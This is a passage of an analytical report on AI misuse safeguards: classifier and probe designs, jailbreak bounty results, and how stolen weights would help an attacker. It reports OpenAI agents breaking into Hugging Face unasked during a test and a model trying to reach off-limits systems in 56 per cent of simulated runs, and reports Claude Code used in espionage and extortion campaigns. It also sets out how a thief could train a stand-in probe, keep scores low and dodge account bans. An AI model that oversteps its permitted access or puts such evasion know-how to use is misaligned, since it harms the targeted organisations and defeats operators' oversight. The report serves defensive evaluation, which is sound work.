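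A public demonstration in February 2025 was a better test of the improved system. Anthropic invited anyone to try to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question together spent about 3,700 hours trying. No one got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants then did. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline universal.

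The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week, whereas on a live service it could have fixed weaknesses as they appeared. Participants also had an automatic grader that checked whether an answer was detailed enough by comparing it with one from an internal model without safeguards. A real attacker would have to try out the instructions to learn whether they worked. A thief who had removed the refusals from a stolen copy could build a similar grader, but could already get the answers from that copy.

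### Reading the answer together with the request

Further testing revealed a weakness in using two separate classifiers. Some jailbreaks led the model to write answers that looked harmless when read without the request. Others hid the request well enough to get past the input classifier, although the attack often became recognisable once the model started to answer.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the pair with one joint classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It checks the request first. Then, while the main model is writing, it repeatedly checks the answer so far alongside the request and can stop the answer.

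To compare the designs, Anthropic paid red-teamers to try to jailbreak them into answering eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the marks of an answer from a model without safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as a serious failure of the system if it succeeded on at least six of the eight.

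The separate classifiers had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries, and the joint classifier had 2 in 226,000. The failure rate per query fell by slightly more than half. Four of the 13 jailbreaks worked on all eight questions, and red-teamers reported spending an average of 27 hours finding them. Only one jailbreak worked on all eight against the joint classifier, and it took 100 hours to find.

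These numbers favour the joint classifier but are too small to show that it is stronger. If the two designs were equally strong, the joint classifier would still have had two or fewer of the 15 failures about a quarter of the time. The designs also guarded different models: the separate classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the joint one guarded Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference, since earlier work had found that a system's resistance depends mainly on its classifiers. Still, the weights and the wrapper changed at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show that the wrapper alone caused the improvement.

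### A cheap first stage

The joint classifier needed about 50 per cent more computation than the pair it replaced, because it used a larger model to check the answers. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this by adding a smaller classifier in front, about a third of the size. The smaller classifier checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious, roughly 10 per cent, to the larger one for a decision. Since the smaller classifier never refuses a request itself, the operator can set it to flag far more traffic than would be tolerable in a filter that blocks requests. Together with newer models and better engineering, this two-stage design cut computation by a factor of 5.4 compared with the joint classifier alone.

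In the bounty programme, this version had 5 serious failures in 569,000 queries, and no jailbreak worked on all eight questions. But according to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme therefore mostly measures how well a system resists its participants, and better-equipped attackers may find universal jailbreaks that the participants missed.

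### Activation probes

In the final version, an activation probe replaces the small classifier as the first stage. As the main model processes each token, it produces a long list of numbers, its internal state. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here the a's are the numbers in the internal state, and the w's and b are values learned in training. A high score means the exchange looks harmful. The main model computes its internal states anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open-weight model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

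Training the probe is harder than the formula suggests. The training examples are labelled only as wholes, but a harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to treat harmless openings as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this in two ways:

- They averaged the score over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single odd word couldn't set off an alarm.
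- They gave most weight in training to the places where the average score was highest. In a harmful exchange, the probe can then ignore the innocent opening. In a harmless one, a confident false alarm carries a heavy penalty, as it should, because one alarm is enough to stop an answer.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe did almost as well as the larger separate classifier, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Their mistakes were also more independent of each other than those of two separate classifiers, so ρ in the earlier two-layer formula was probably lower. Combining the probe and the classifier worked better than using either alone.

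The final system uses this combination for anything the probe finds suspicious, which is about 5.5 per cent of traffic:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In an invented example, the system blocks any exchange with a final score above zero. If an attacker lowers the classifier's score to −1 but the probe's score is still 2, the final score is 0.65 and the system blocks the exchange. The attacker therefore has to lower both scores at once in exchanges that reach the second stage.

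The table compares the four versions. Cost is relative to the separate classifiers, and the last column shows the share of live traffic each version refused.

| Version | Model guarded | Serious failures | Queries | Failures per million queries | Cost | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 19 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Joint classifier | Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 9 | 150% | 0.038% |
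| Two stages | Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 9 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. After 30 hours, they found one serious failure, a jailbreak that worked on at least six of the eight questions. That makes it universal by the usual definition, including the paper's own. "No universal jailbreak" is accurate only in the strict sense that no jailbreak worked on all eight.

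The three later versions together had 8 serious failures in 993,000 queries. Chance alone would produce such a large improvement over the separate classifiers less than 5 per cent of the time, so the newer designs are probably better. However, the campaigns also differed in ways that could have affected how many failures red-teamers found. For the last two versions, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave red-teamers sample questions with marking schemes.

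The savings are clearer. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system would add about 1 per cent to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7 per cent for the first generation. The 0.05 per cent refusal rate comes from a month in which the system classified real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, a filter with that false refusal rate would stop about five harmless requests for every harmful one it caught, far fewer than the laboratory filters would.

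Anthropic presents this as a fall of 87 per cent from the original 0.38 per cent. Most of that fall came with a later version of the old design, which used separate classifiers and refused only 0.073 per cent of live traffic. The two intermediate versions refused slightly less than the final one.

None of these figures covers mistakes in the software that connects the parts. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that ordinary bugs could act as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the system end to end. An attacker with a stolen copy of the weights could find such bugs only on the live service.

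### What a thief can do about a probe

Someone who steals the main model can reproduce every internal state that an activation probe reads, but doesn't have the probe's weights, which turn those states into a score.

In the example of the 27-billion-weight model, the probe would have only about 188,000 of those numbers, which would fit in a file smaller than a megabyte. An intruder who found the file could copy it almost instantly. But the probe can't leak the way a system prompt can, because the main model never receives it as text and so can't repeat it to a user.

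A thief without the probe's file could train a replacement. This would take very little computing power and a set of harmful and harmless exchanges, which an open-weight guard model could help label. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on about a quarter of their training data and found that using more didn't help, so the thief may not need a very large set. The thief could then search for inputs that overcome the main model's refusals and get a low score from the home-made probe.

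An attacker could gain a lot by keeping the probe's score low throughout an exchange, because the separate second-stage classifier would then never receive it. This is hard, since the probe escalates about a hundred times as much traffic as the system finally blocks, and the attack would have to look as innocent as ordinary requests. But the attacker could practise it offline.

Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than other classifiers because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal states. That seems reasonable when the attacker is an outsider who never observes those states, but someone who has stolen the model can measure how each change to an input affects them. The red-teamers in Anthropic's programme had only black-box access, so their results don't show how well the probe would resist someone with the weights. The simple probes in Alotaibi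 and Ahmed's laboratory tests did little even against jailbreaks that nobody had tuned to evade them.

After a theft, the operator can quickly train a new probe, and an attack tuned to a copy of the old one might not work on it. But the replacement would achieve little if both probes learned to recognise the same patterns in the main model's internal states. The operator could be more confident after also retraining the main model, because the thief's copy would then no longer produce the same internal states as the deployed one.

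Anthropic made the separate classifier in the second stage by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that the company also sells. A thief who took Haiku's weights along with those of the main model would have the model from which the classifier was made. Tan and colleagues found that attacks that work on a model often also work on versions fine-tuned from it, although they tested this on chat models and not on classifiers.

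### Stolen weights help with the easier part

In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack with only black-box access produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

The attack targeted only the classifiers. To overcome the main model's own refusals, AISI used a basic jailbreak that a person had found, and it describes such jailbreaks as much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers. This evidence suggests that stealing the main model's weights helps most with the easier part of the attack. A thief could use the weights to study the refusals, which skilled attackers can already overcome without them, but would learn far less about the classifiers, which took AISI months of research to defeat.

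A thief without a good copy of the classifiers also has to carry out the classifier part of the attack largely on the live service. AISI's attack sent about 660,000 queries to Anthropic's system and 800,000 to OpenAI's. The queries cost only a few hundred dollars in each case, so money is not much of an obstacle. But AISI used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. On an ordinary account, repeated refusals would probably have led to a ban long before the attack succeeded.

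If the operator refused half of 660,000 queries and banned each account after 100 refusals, the attacker would need about 3,300 accounts. A lone criminal would struggle to get that many, but a well-funded organisation might, since the companies that US agencies accuse of copying American models allegedly sent millions of requests through proxies.

AISI also says that a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with AISI's help. Anthropic designed its classifiers to stop less skilled people with less time, and the result doesn't show that such people could now get past them.

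AISI doubts that better classifiers alone will stop attacks of this kind. It recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions, because a few hundred thousand similar queries stand out even if each one looks unremarkable by itself. This monitoring would stay with the operator after a theft, even if the thief also took every classifier.

The attack also shows a problem with measuring safeguards by failures per query. If AISI's 660,000 queries had counted as one serious failure, the rate would have been about 1.5 per million, better than any version in Anthropic's table, even though the attacker would have ended up with a universal jailbreak. When an attacker can automate the work, the safeguards hold only if the operator stops the search before it succeeds.

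### How much ability a jailbroken model loses

An attacker who gets past the safeguards also needs a useful answer. Elaborate jailbreaks can make the model worse at the task, because it has to decode a disguised request or follow complicated instructions while solving the problem. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks used against the first generation of classifiers. On a set of difficult science questions, one jailbreak reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74 per cent to 49 per cent, and the other reduced it to 32 per cent. This loss seemed to give defenders some extra protection, because a model that gets two thirds of the answers wrong is a poor guide to anything dangerous.

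The protection appears to shrink as models improve. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and measured the models' performance on five sets of multiple-choice biology questions. The questions were harmless stand-ins for the harmful ones the jailbreaks were designed for. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

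Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five models, lost 33.1 per cent of its normal score on average, or 20.4 percentage points of accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7 per cent, or 7.1 percentage points, when it had the maximum time to reason. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 did better on every set of questions than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

Much of the difference came from decoding. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks encoded the request, and the larger models could decode several codes that Haiku couldn't. This may also be a problem for guard models, which are usually smaller than the models they protect and so may be unable to decode a request that the main model can. Anthropic's second-stage classifier is a fine-tuned Haiku 4.5, although it can treat a strange code as suspicious without decoding it. A probe may also help, because it uses the internal states of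 the model that did the decoding.

The loss also depended on the type of task. On average, the models lost 12 per cent of their performance on the questions that depend most on remembered facts and 22 per cent on those that require the most reasoning. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 trained without refusals carried out a longer task by itself, and some of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40 per cent. Multiple-choice scores may therefore understate how much a jailbreak would hinder someone who wants the model to run a whole project.

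Another reason not to treat 7.7 per cent as the typical performance loss from a successful attack is that most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers. AISI's automated attack still does, and it reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only about 2 per cent. When Zhu and colleagues ran the attack again, between 92 and 100 per cent of 25 harmful test requests got past the latest deployed classifier, depending on the model behind it. Exchanges were judged one at a time in that test, so it didn't include the monitoring across interactions that AISI recommends.

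Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic conclude that companies shouldn't count on jailbreaks making a model less capable when they argue that it is safe to release. They studied only Claude models, and they assume that a jailbreak hinders harmful and harmless biology equally. Someone with stolen weights can remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning instead. Earlier research that they cite found that this barely reduces a model's ability, so the stolen copy can give better answers than a jailbroken live service running the same weights.

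### How long experts need

AISI also measures safeguards by the time its experts need to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. For the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that worked on questions about biological misuse. The second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI had still found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested.

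Times also vary widely within a single system. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads this work at AISI, says that with one model his team needed about 5 hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The weights were the same in both cases, but the company had invested more in protecting against biological misuse. That investment may have gone into both classifiers that cover only biology and extra refusal training on biological questions, so the example doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the wrapper.

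Stolen weights would probably be most useful for attacking the live service on subjects that its classifiers don't protect well. There, the main model's refusals may be the only serious obstacle, and a thief can study those offline. But if an expert can overcome those refusals in 10 minutes without the weights, the theft saves very little time. On well-protected subjects, the thief still has to get past the classifiers.

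Companies also differ widely. Davies reports that recent models from some providers took about 30 minutes to break and others about 5 hours. More capable models aren't necessarily better protected. In a public competition that AISI helped to run, capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems, according to a summary of Davies's talk. This is consistent with the wrapper providing much of the protection, but the comparison was between different models, and attackers who have the weights can also remove refusals directly.

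Davies acknowledges that these times are rough. They depend on the skill of a small team that has practised for years, and a beginner would probably take far longer. They also measure whether the model complied with harmful requests, not whether a beginner could use the answers.

Results for models released in 2026 are mixed. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls the model's safeguards OpenAI's strongest, but AISI developed a universal jailbreak for malicious hacking requests in six hours, according to the technology news site The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

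In a June statement cited by Quartz (2026), Anthropic said that the US government, AISI and other outside organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking Claude Fable 5's safeguards before its launch without finding a universal jailbreak. If so, Fable 5 did better than every system in AISI's report of six months earlier. Anthropic is slightly more cautious about its safeguards against hacking, which it describes as extremely difficult but not impossible to break.

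Fable 5 is also an unusually clear example of how a wrapper can make one set of weights behave like two products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which the company offers only to vetted partners, but adds classifiers for subjects such as hacking and biology. When the classifiers detect hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Fable 5 therefore scores about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, while Mythos 5 scores far higher. These tests did not use jailbreaks, so the gap shows what the classifiers withhold from normal users, not how well they resist attack. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would have the weights of Mythos 5 without the added classifiers.

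OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's own hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that weren't refused therefore fell by about four fifths. OpenAI attributes this to new training methods, so most of the improvement should be in the weights, which a thief would take. The deployed system also has classifiers, including some that read internal states, which OpenAI added for GPT-5.6.

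In Astra's system card, OpenAI says that it tests the model against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. A thief with the weights of GPT-5.6 Sol might therefore find that many old jailbreaks fail on Astra even without its classifiers.

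## Records from systems in use

Some companies now sell the same model weights as two products with different safeguards. Their documents therefore contain comparisons that outsiders couldn't make, and their incident reports show what real attackers have obtained.

### One model, two products

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Anthropic states that the two models have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos 5.1 directly. Members of one verification programme get looser safeguards on the life sciences, and Anthropic planned to loosen the safeguards on hacking for members of another. Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.1 indirectly, through a product that searches their code for security flaws.

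Fable 5.1's safeguard against hacking follows the final version of Constitutional Classifiers, with a probe and then a classifier. When the safeguard blocks an exchange, most of Anthropic's interfaces send the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8, as with Fable 5.

When a request is flagged, the live service answers it with Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5.1, the model a thief would hold. A flagged jailbreak that was tuned on the stolen copy therefore reaches a different model, and even if it works there, the attacker gets only what Opus 4.8 can do.

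Anthropic tells users when the classifier fires. That is fair to customers, but it also gives attackers the kind of clue that McKenzie and colleagues advised companies to hide. Frontier AI development was briefly an exception. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it intended to make the model less useful for that work without telling users, by methods such as changing the prompt. After strong objections, it switched to a visible hand-off within 48 hours, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A hidden safeguard would be harder for a thief to diagnose, because the service would still answer, but less well.

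With all safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote a full working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on known flaws in an older version of the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's defences removed. Anthropic gives no matching score for Fable 5.1 that would show how much of this help the wrapper withholds. It infers that Fable 5.1, like Fable 5, would score almost the same as Opus 4.8, because the classifiers fired consistently in all its hacking tests. That inference is reasonable for undisguised requests, but it doesn't cover attackers who disguise what they want.

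The evidence on systems in use comes mostly from outside testers. One firm, Trajectory Labs, tested Fable 5.1 over about 74 hours and 6,500 requests and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that all 11 involved only requests its policy permits. In ten of them, the testers had divided an exploit into parts that each looked defensive or educational. Four of the ten ended in a working exploit, although a second, weaker model had supplied the decisive steps. Another firm, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker on 200 harmful or borderline questions and got useful information on two of them.

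Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results unaided, and it may well be right. But Anthropic also decided which breaks of its own safeguard counted. It reports these attacks only for the guarded version, so the results don't show how many would have succeeded on the same weights without the classifiers.

### The same weights with and without a system prompt

Anthropic directly measured the effect of the system prompt. It sent the model plainly harmful requests in seven languages, first through the developer interface without a system prompt, and then on its consumer site, claude.ai, with a nearly final version of the site's system prompt. The production classifiers were off both times. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that received a harmful answer and the percentage of harmless requests that the model refused.

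| Model | Harmful answers, no system prompt | Harmful answers, claude.ai | False refusals, no system prompt | False refusals, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Opus 5 | 3.66 | 1.46 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.54 |
| Fable 5 | 3.06 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

Adding a system prompt made harmful answers from Fable 5.1 about eleven times rarer, which moved it from the worst of the four models to practically level with the best. Ranking the models by studying copies without system prompts would therefore give the wrong order for the deployed systems.

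The older experiments on system prompts used small models, some of which barely followed their instructions. These figures suggest that current frontier models follow safety instructions much more closely, with less than one extra false refusal in a hundred. But the requests contained no jailbreaks, so the eleven-fold drop doesn't show how many of a thief's attacks the prompt would stop. Many of the failures were also mild. Most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, where it tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related details to reduce harm, and Anthropic graded such answers strictly.

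### Why Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government imposed the controls because it had learned that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for the researchers and had written code showing how to exploit one of them.

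Anthropic disputes that Amazon's bypass of Fable 5's classifiers was serious. Every other model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them reaches only material of little use. It says Amazon's technique got only this far.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. This comes close to a before-and-after test of the wrapper, because Anthropic describes a change to the classifier and none to the model. A company can evidently block a known technique within weeks without changing the weights. However, Anthropic doesn't say how often the technique worked before, and the 99 per cent figure applies to the technique as reported,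 not to later versions of it. The new classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often.

What counts as a bypass can change too. By September, Fable 5.1 let any user search source code for vulnerabilities, so some requests like those in Amazon's report may no longer need a jailbreak.

### When removing the filters changes almost nothing

OpenAI also offers GPT-6 Astra under different rules for different users. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the widely released version helps to review and patch code but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw can be used. Fuller access starts with a small group of testers and then expands through Daybreak, a programme for approved defenders. The programme's first tier is called Daybreak Blue.

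According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests for proof-of-concept exploits with standard access and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks like those security teams run on their own systems, the figures were 7.4 and 76.9 per cent. The pattern was similar for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which went from 5 to 90 per cent on exploits and from 8 to 66 per cent on simulated attacks.

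OpenAI states that Daybreak Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, so the difference between Sol with and without Daybreak Blue comes from those filters. Astra also has a refusal setting that OpenAI can make stricter for particular accounts, so a difference between two Astra tiers may not come from the filters alone.

A second test, which used more advanced hacking requests such as chaining several exploits together or getting around a login, gave nearly the opposite result. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of these requests with its filters and 2.0 per cent without them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI made by training Sol further, completed 95 per cent. Almost all of the increase came from the change in weights. Astra completed only 3.5 per cent even with Daybreak Blue.

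The two results are consistent if the filters and the model's own refusals can each stop the advanced requests. Removing only one then has little effect because the other still blocks them, as with the attempts in the four-cell comparison that either the wrapper or the weights would stop. The results don't include GPT-5.6-Cyber behind the standard filters, a test that would show what the filters can stop when the model doesn't refuse.

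System prompts, filters and guard models can be the main difference between a stolen model and the deployed system for one kind of request and nearly irrelevant for another, even with the same weights. A thief who took GPT-5.6 Sol would be free of the filters immediately, but would probably have to train the model further, as OpenAI did, for the most dangerous requests.

None of these requests involved a jailbreak. Some of OpenAI's most striking results come from a product that few people can use. For example, OpenAI notes that Astra's perfect score on a test of exploit development came from Daybreak Blue, not the default service.

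### The wrapper depends on the entrance

The same model can have different protections depending on how a customer accesses it. The table lists differences that Anthropic and OpenAI have documented for Fable 5.1 and Astra. OpenAI's misuse classifiers check for dangerous requests from users, and a separate agent monitor checks for signs that the model is doing something the user didn't ask for.

| Entrance | Safeguards | Particular features |
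|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | Safety instructions in the system prompt; probe and classifiers | Sends flagged requests to an older model |
| Anthropic's developer interface | Probe and classifiers | Customers supply their own system prompt |
| ChatGPT and Codex | Misuse classifiers; agent monitor | Users can sometimes review a paused task and resume it |
| OpenAI's Responses API | Misuse classifiers; agent monitor | The monitor can't pause some requests, because it can't link them into one conversation |
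| OpenAI's Chat Completions API | Misuse classifiers | No agent monitor |

Customers could also choose whether Fable 5 refused flagged requests or handed them to Opus 4.8, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Some customers reach a model through a cloud company or other reseller instead of directly through its developer. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it reopened its own services first and promised to follow on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible. Vercel, which gives customers access to many companies' models through one gateway, had also cut off Fable 5 for all its users, as it announced in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*. The developer can evidently withdraw a model from resellers, but these announcements don't show which filters check a request that arrives through a reseller.

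Government versions may also differ. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security customers, and said the models refuse less often when working with classified material.

Attackers will choose the least protected way to reach a model. If a jailbreak developed on a bare copy fails on claude.ai only because of the site's system prompt, it may still work through the developer interface, where that prompt is absent. A company that wants to know how well its model resists attack has to test each interface, because a jailbreak's failure on one is weak evidence about the others.

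### Harms that the classifiers don't cover

Companies build classifiers for particular dangers. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the classifiers on Fable 5 cover hacking, biology, chemistry, attempts to copy the model through its answers, and the development of frontier AI. In OpenAI's misuse system, a fast first stage checks whether a conversation concerns hacking, biology or chemistry. If it does, a second model determines whether to block the answer. A request for help with fraud or a violent attack may never trigger either stage.

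Such a person still faces the model's refusal training and the company's usage rules. OpenAI also combines warning signs from several conversations to help Astra recognise users who may be at risk of self-harm or violence. But the model itself has to do more of the work, and until recently it did so rather poorly under attack. OpenAI tested its models with jailbreaks that automated attackers had written to defeat earlier versions, without the production safeguards:

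| Subject of the request | Refused by GPT-5.6 Sol | Refused by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's biology figures describe the model rather than the product, because customers used it behind classifiers that would have blocked some of these attacks. The misuse system had no such classifier for violence, so the model's own weakness mattered more there. Most of these jailbreaks fail on Astra even without a filter. A thief who had stolen Sol and collected jailbreaks for violent requests would therefore find them useless against Astra because of its new weights, not the safeguards around it. The choice of jailbreaks exaggerates the contrast between the two models, because attackers had aimed them at older models. To check that Astra hadn't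 merely learned to recognise the attacks it was trained on, OpenAI took half of the jailbreaks from an attacker it had not used in training.

The company and an outsider may disagree about what is harmful, even within a covered subject. When the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards on, the model refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered the rest, about one in six, although SecureBio had cautioned in its earlier assessment of Sol that such answers can vary greatly in risk. Astra allowed 95.3 per cent of harmless requests, down from 99 per cent for Sol.

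### Misuse that got through

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored them. The attackers succeeded in a small number of cases and obtained login details and private data. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, although it sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret.

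The attackers had lied about who they were and split the operation into tasks that each looked innocent. Neither Claude's refusal training nor any check on individual exchanges stopped them. According to Anthropic, their sustained activity eventually led to their detection. They could work undisturbed until the company noticed the activity in mid-September. It then spent ten days establishing the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying victims.

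In August 2025, Anthropic described a similar, earlier case in which a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. Anthropic banned the accounts and then developed a classifier for this sort of activity. In both cases, the operator's review of its own traffic was the protection that worked, but only after some of the damage was done.

These attackers did not need stolen weights, because they could get help from the deployed model by disguising their purpose. A stolen copy would mainly have let them avoid detection.

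Nobody can calculate a failure rate from such reports, because Anthropic decides what to investigate and publish, and it can't report a campaign it never noticed. The published cases would look the same whether it catches half of all serious misuse or one case in fifty. They do show that determined attackers have got past deployed safeguards, and they include at least one example of how such attackers were eventually caught.

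In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, which was run without the safeguards used on OpenAI's public products. No user had asked them to break in. After retrospective tests, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. In a later simulation without those safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to access similar off-limits systems in 56 per cent of runs. This supports the view that a wrapper can restrain what a model does as well as what it writes, but OpenAI was judging its own products in a hypothetical case.

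### What bans add against a prepared attacker

Both companies monitor accounts as well as individual requests. When an account passes set risk thresholds, OpenAI examines it more closely, usually with software and sometimes with staff. It may then monitor the account more, restrict it, ask the user to apply for vetted access, or ban it. It can also put the account on Astra's stricter refusal setting, which blocks most borderline hacking requests that other customers are allowed to make. A jailbreak that a thief practised against the ordinary setting might then fail, even though the weights and filters have not changed.

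Monitoring of this kind works best against people who search for a jailbreak on the live service, as AISI did with hundreds of thousands of queries. A thief can do much of that search offline. Suppose the operator flags 5 per cent of an attacker's messages at random. The chance of at least one flag is over 99 per cent after 100 messages but only 40 per cent after ten, and one flag will rarely lead to a ban. If the thief needs to send only ten messages to the live service, the operator will probably learn of the attack too late or not at all.

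But offline practice shortens only the search for a jailbreak, not its use. The espionage campaign took a great deal of activity on the live service, however much the attackers had prepared. OpenAI similarly assumes that an attacker seeking biological weapons would need repeated help with problems as they come up, so it worries less about a single bad answer. A long operation gives the service's operator many more chances to detect misuse than a request for a single fact or piece of code, which takes few messages. A thief could leave fewer traces by using the stolen copy for most of the work and the live service only for what a newer model does better.

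A company can't review conversations it hasn't kept. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic keeps business customers' data from Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability for 30 days. OpenAI has agreed with some customers to keep none of their data. Many people may also share one business customer's account on OpenAI's developer interface. OpenAI lets such customers attach an identifier to each end user, so that it can act against one person without cutting off everyone else.

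Identity checks make it harder for an attacker to open another account after a ban. The checks are strictest for services with the loosest safeguards. For Daybreak, OpenAI verifies identities and requires legal declarations, and since September 2026 it has required individual users to log in with a hardware security key. This makes a stolen password much less useful, though OpenAI still plans for trusted accounts being compromised. Ordinary accounts face weaker checks. When Fable 5 was suspended, for example, Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals. An attacker who has prepared offline may need to replace only a few banned accounts.
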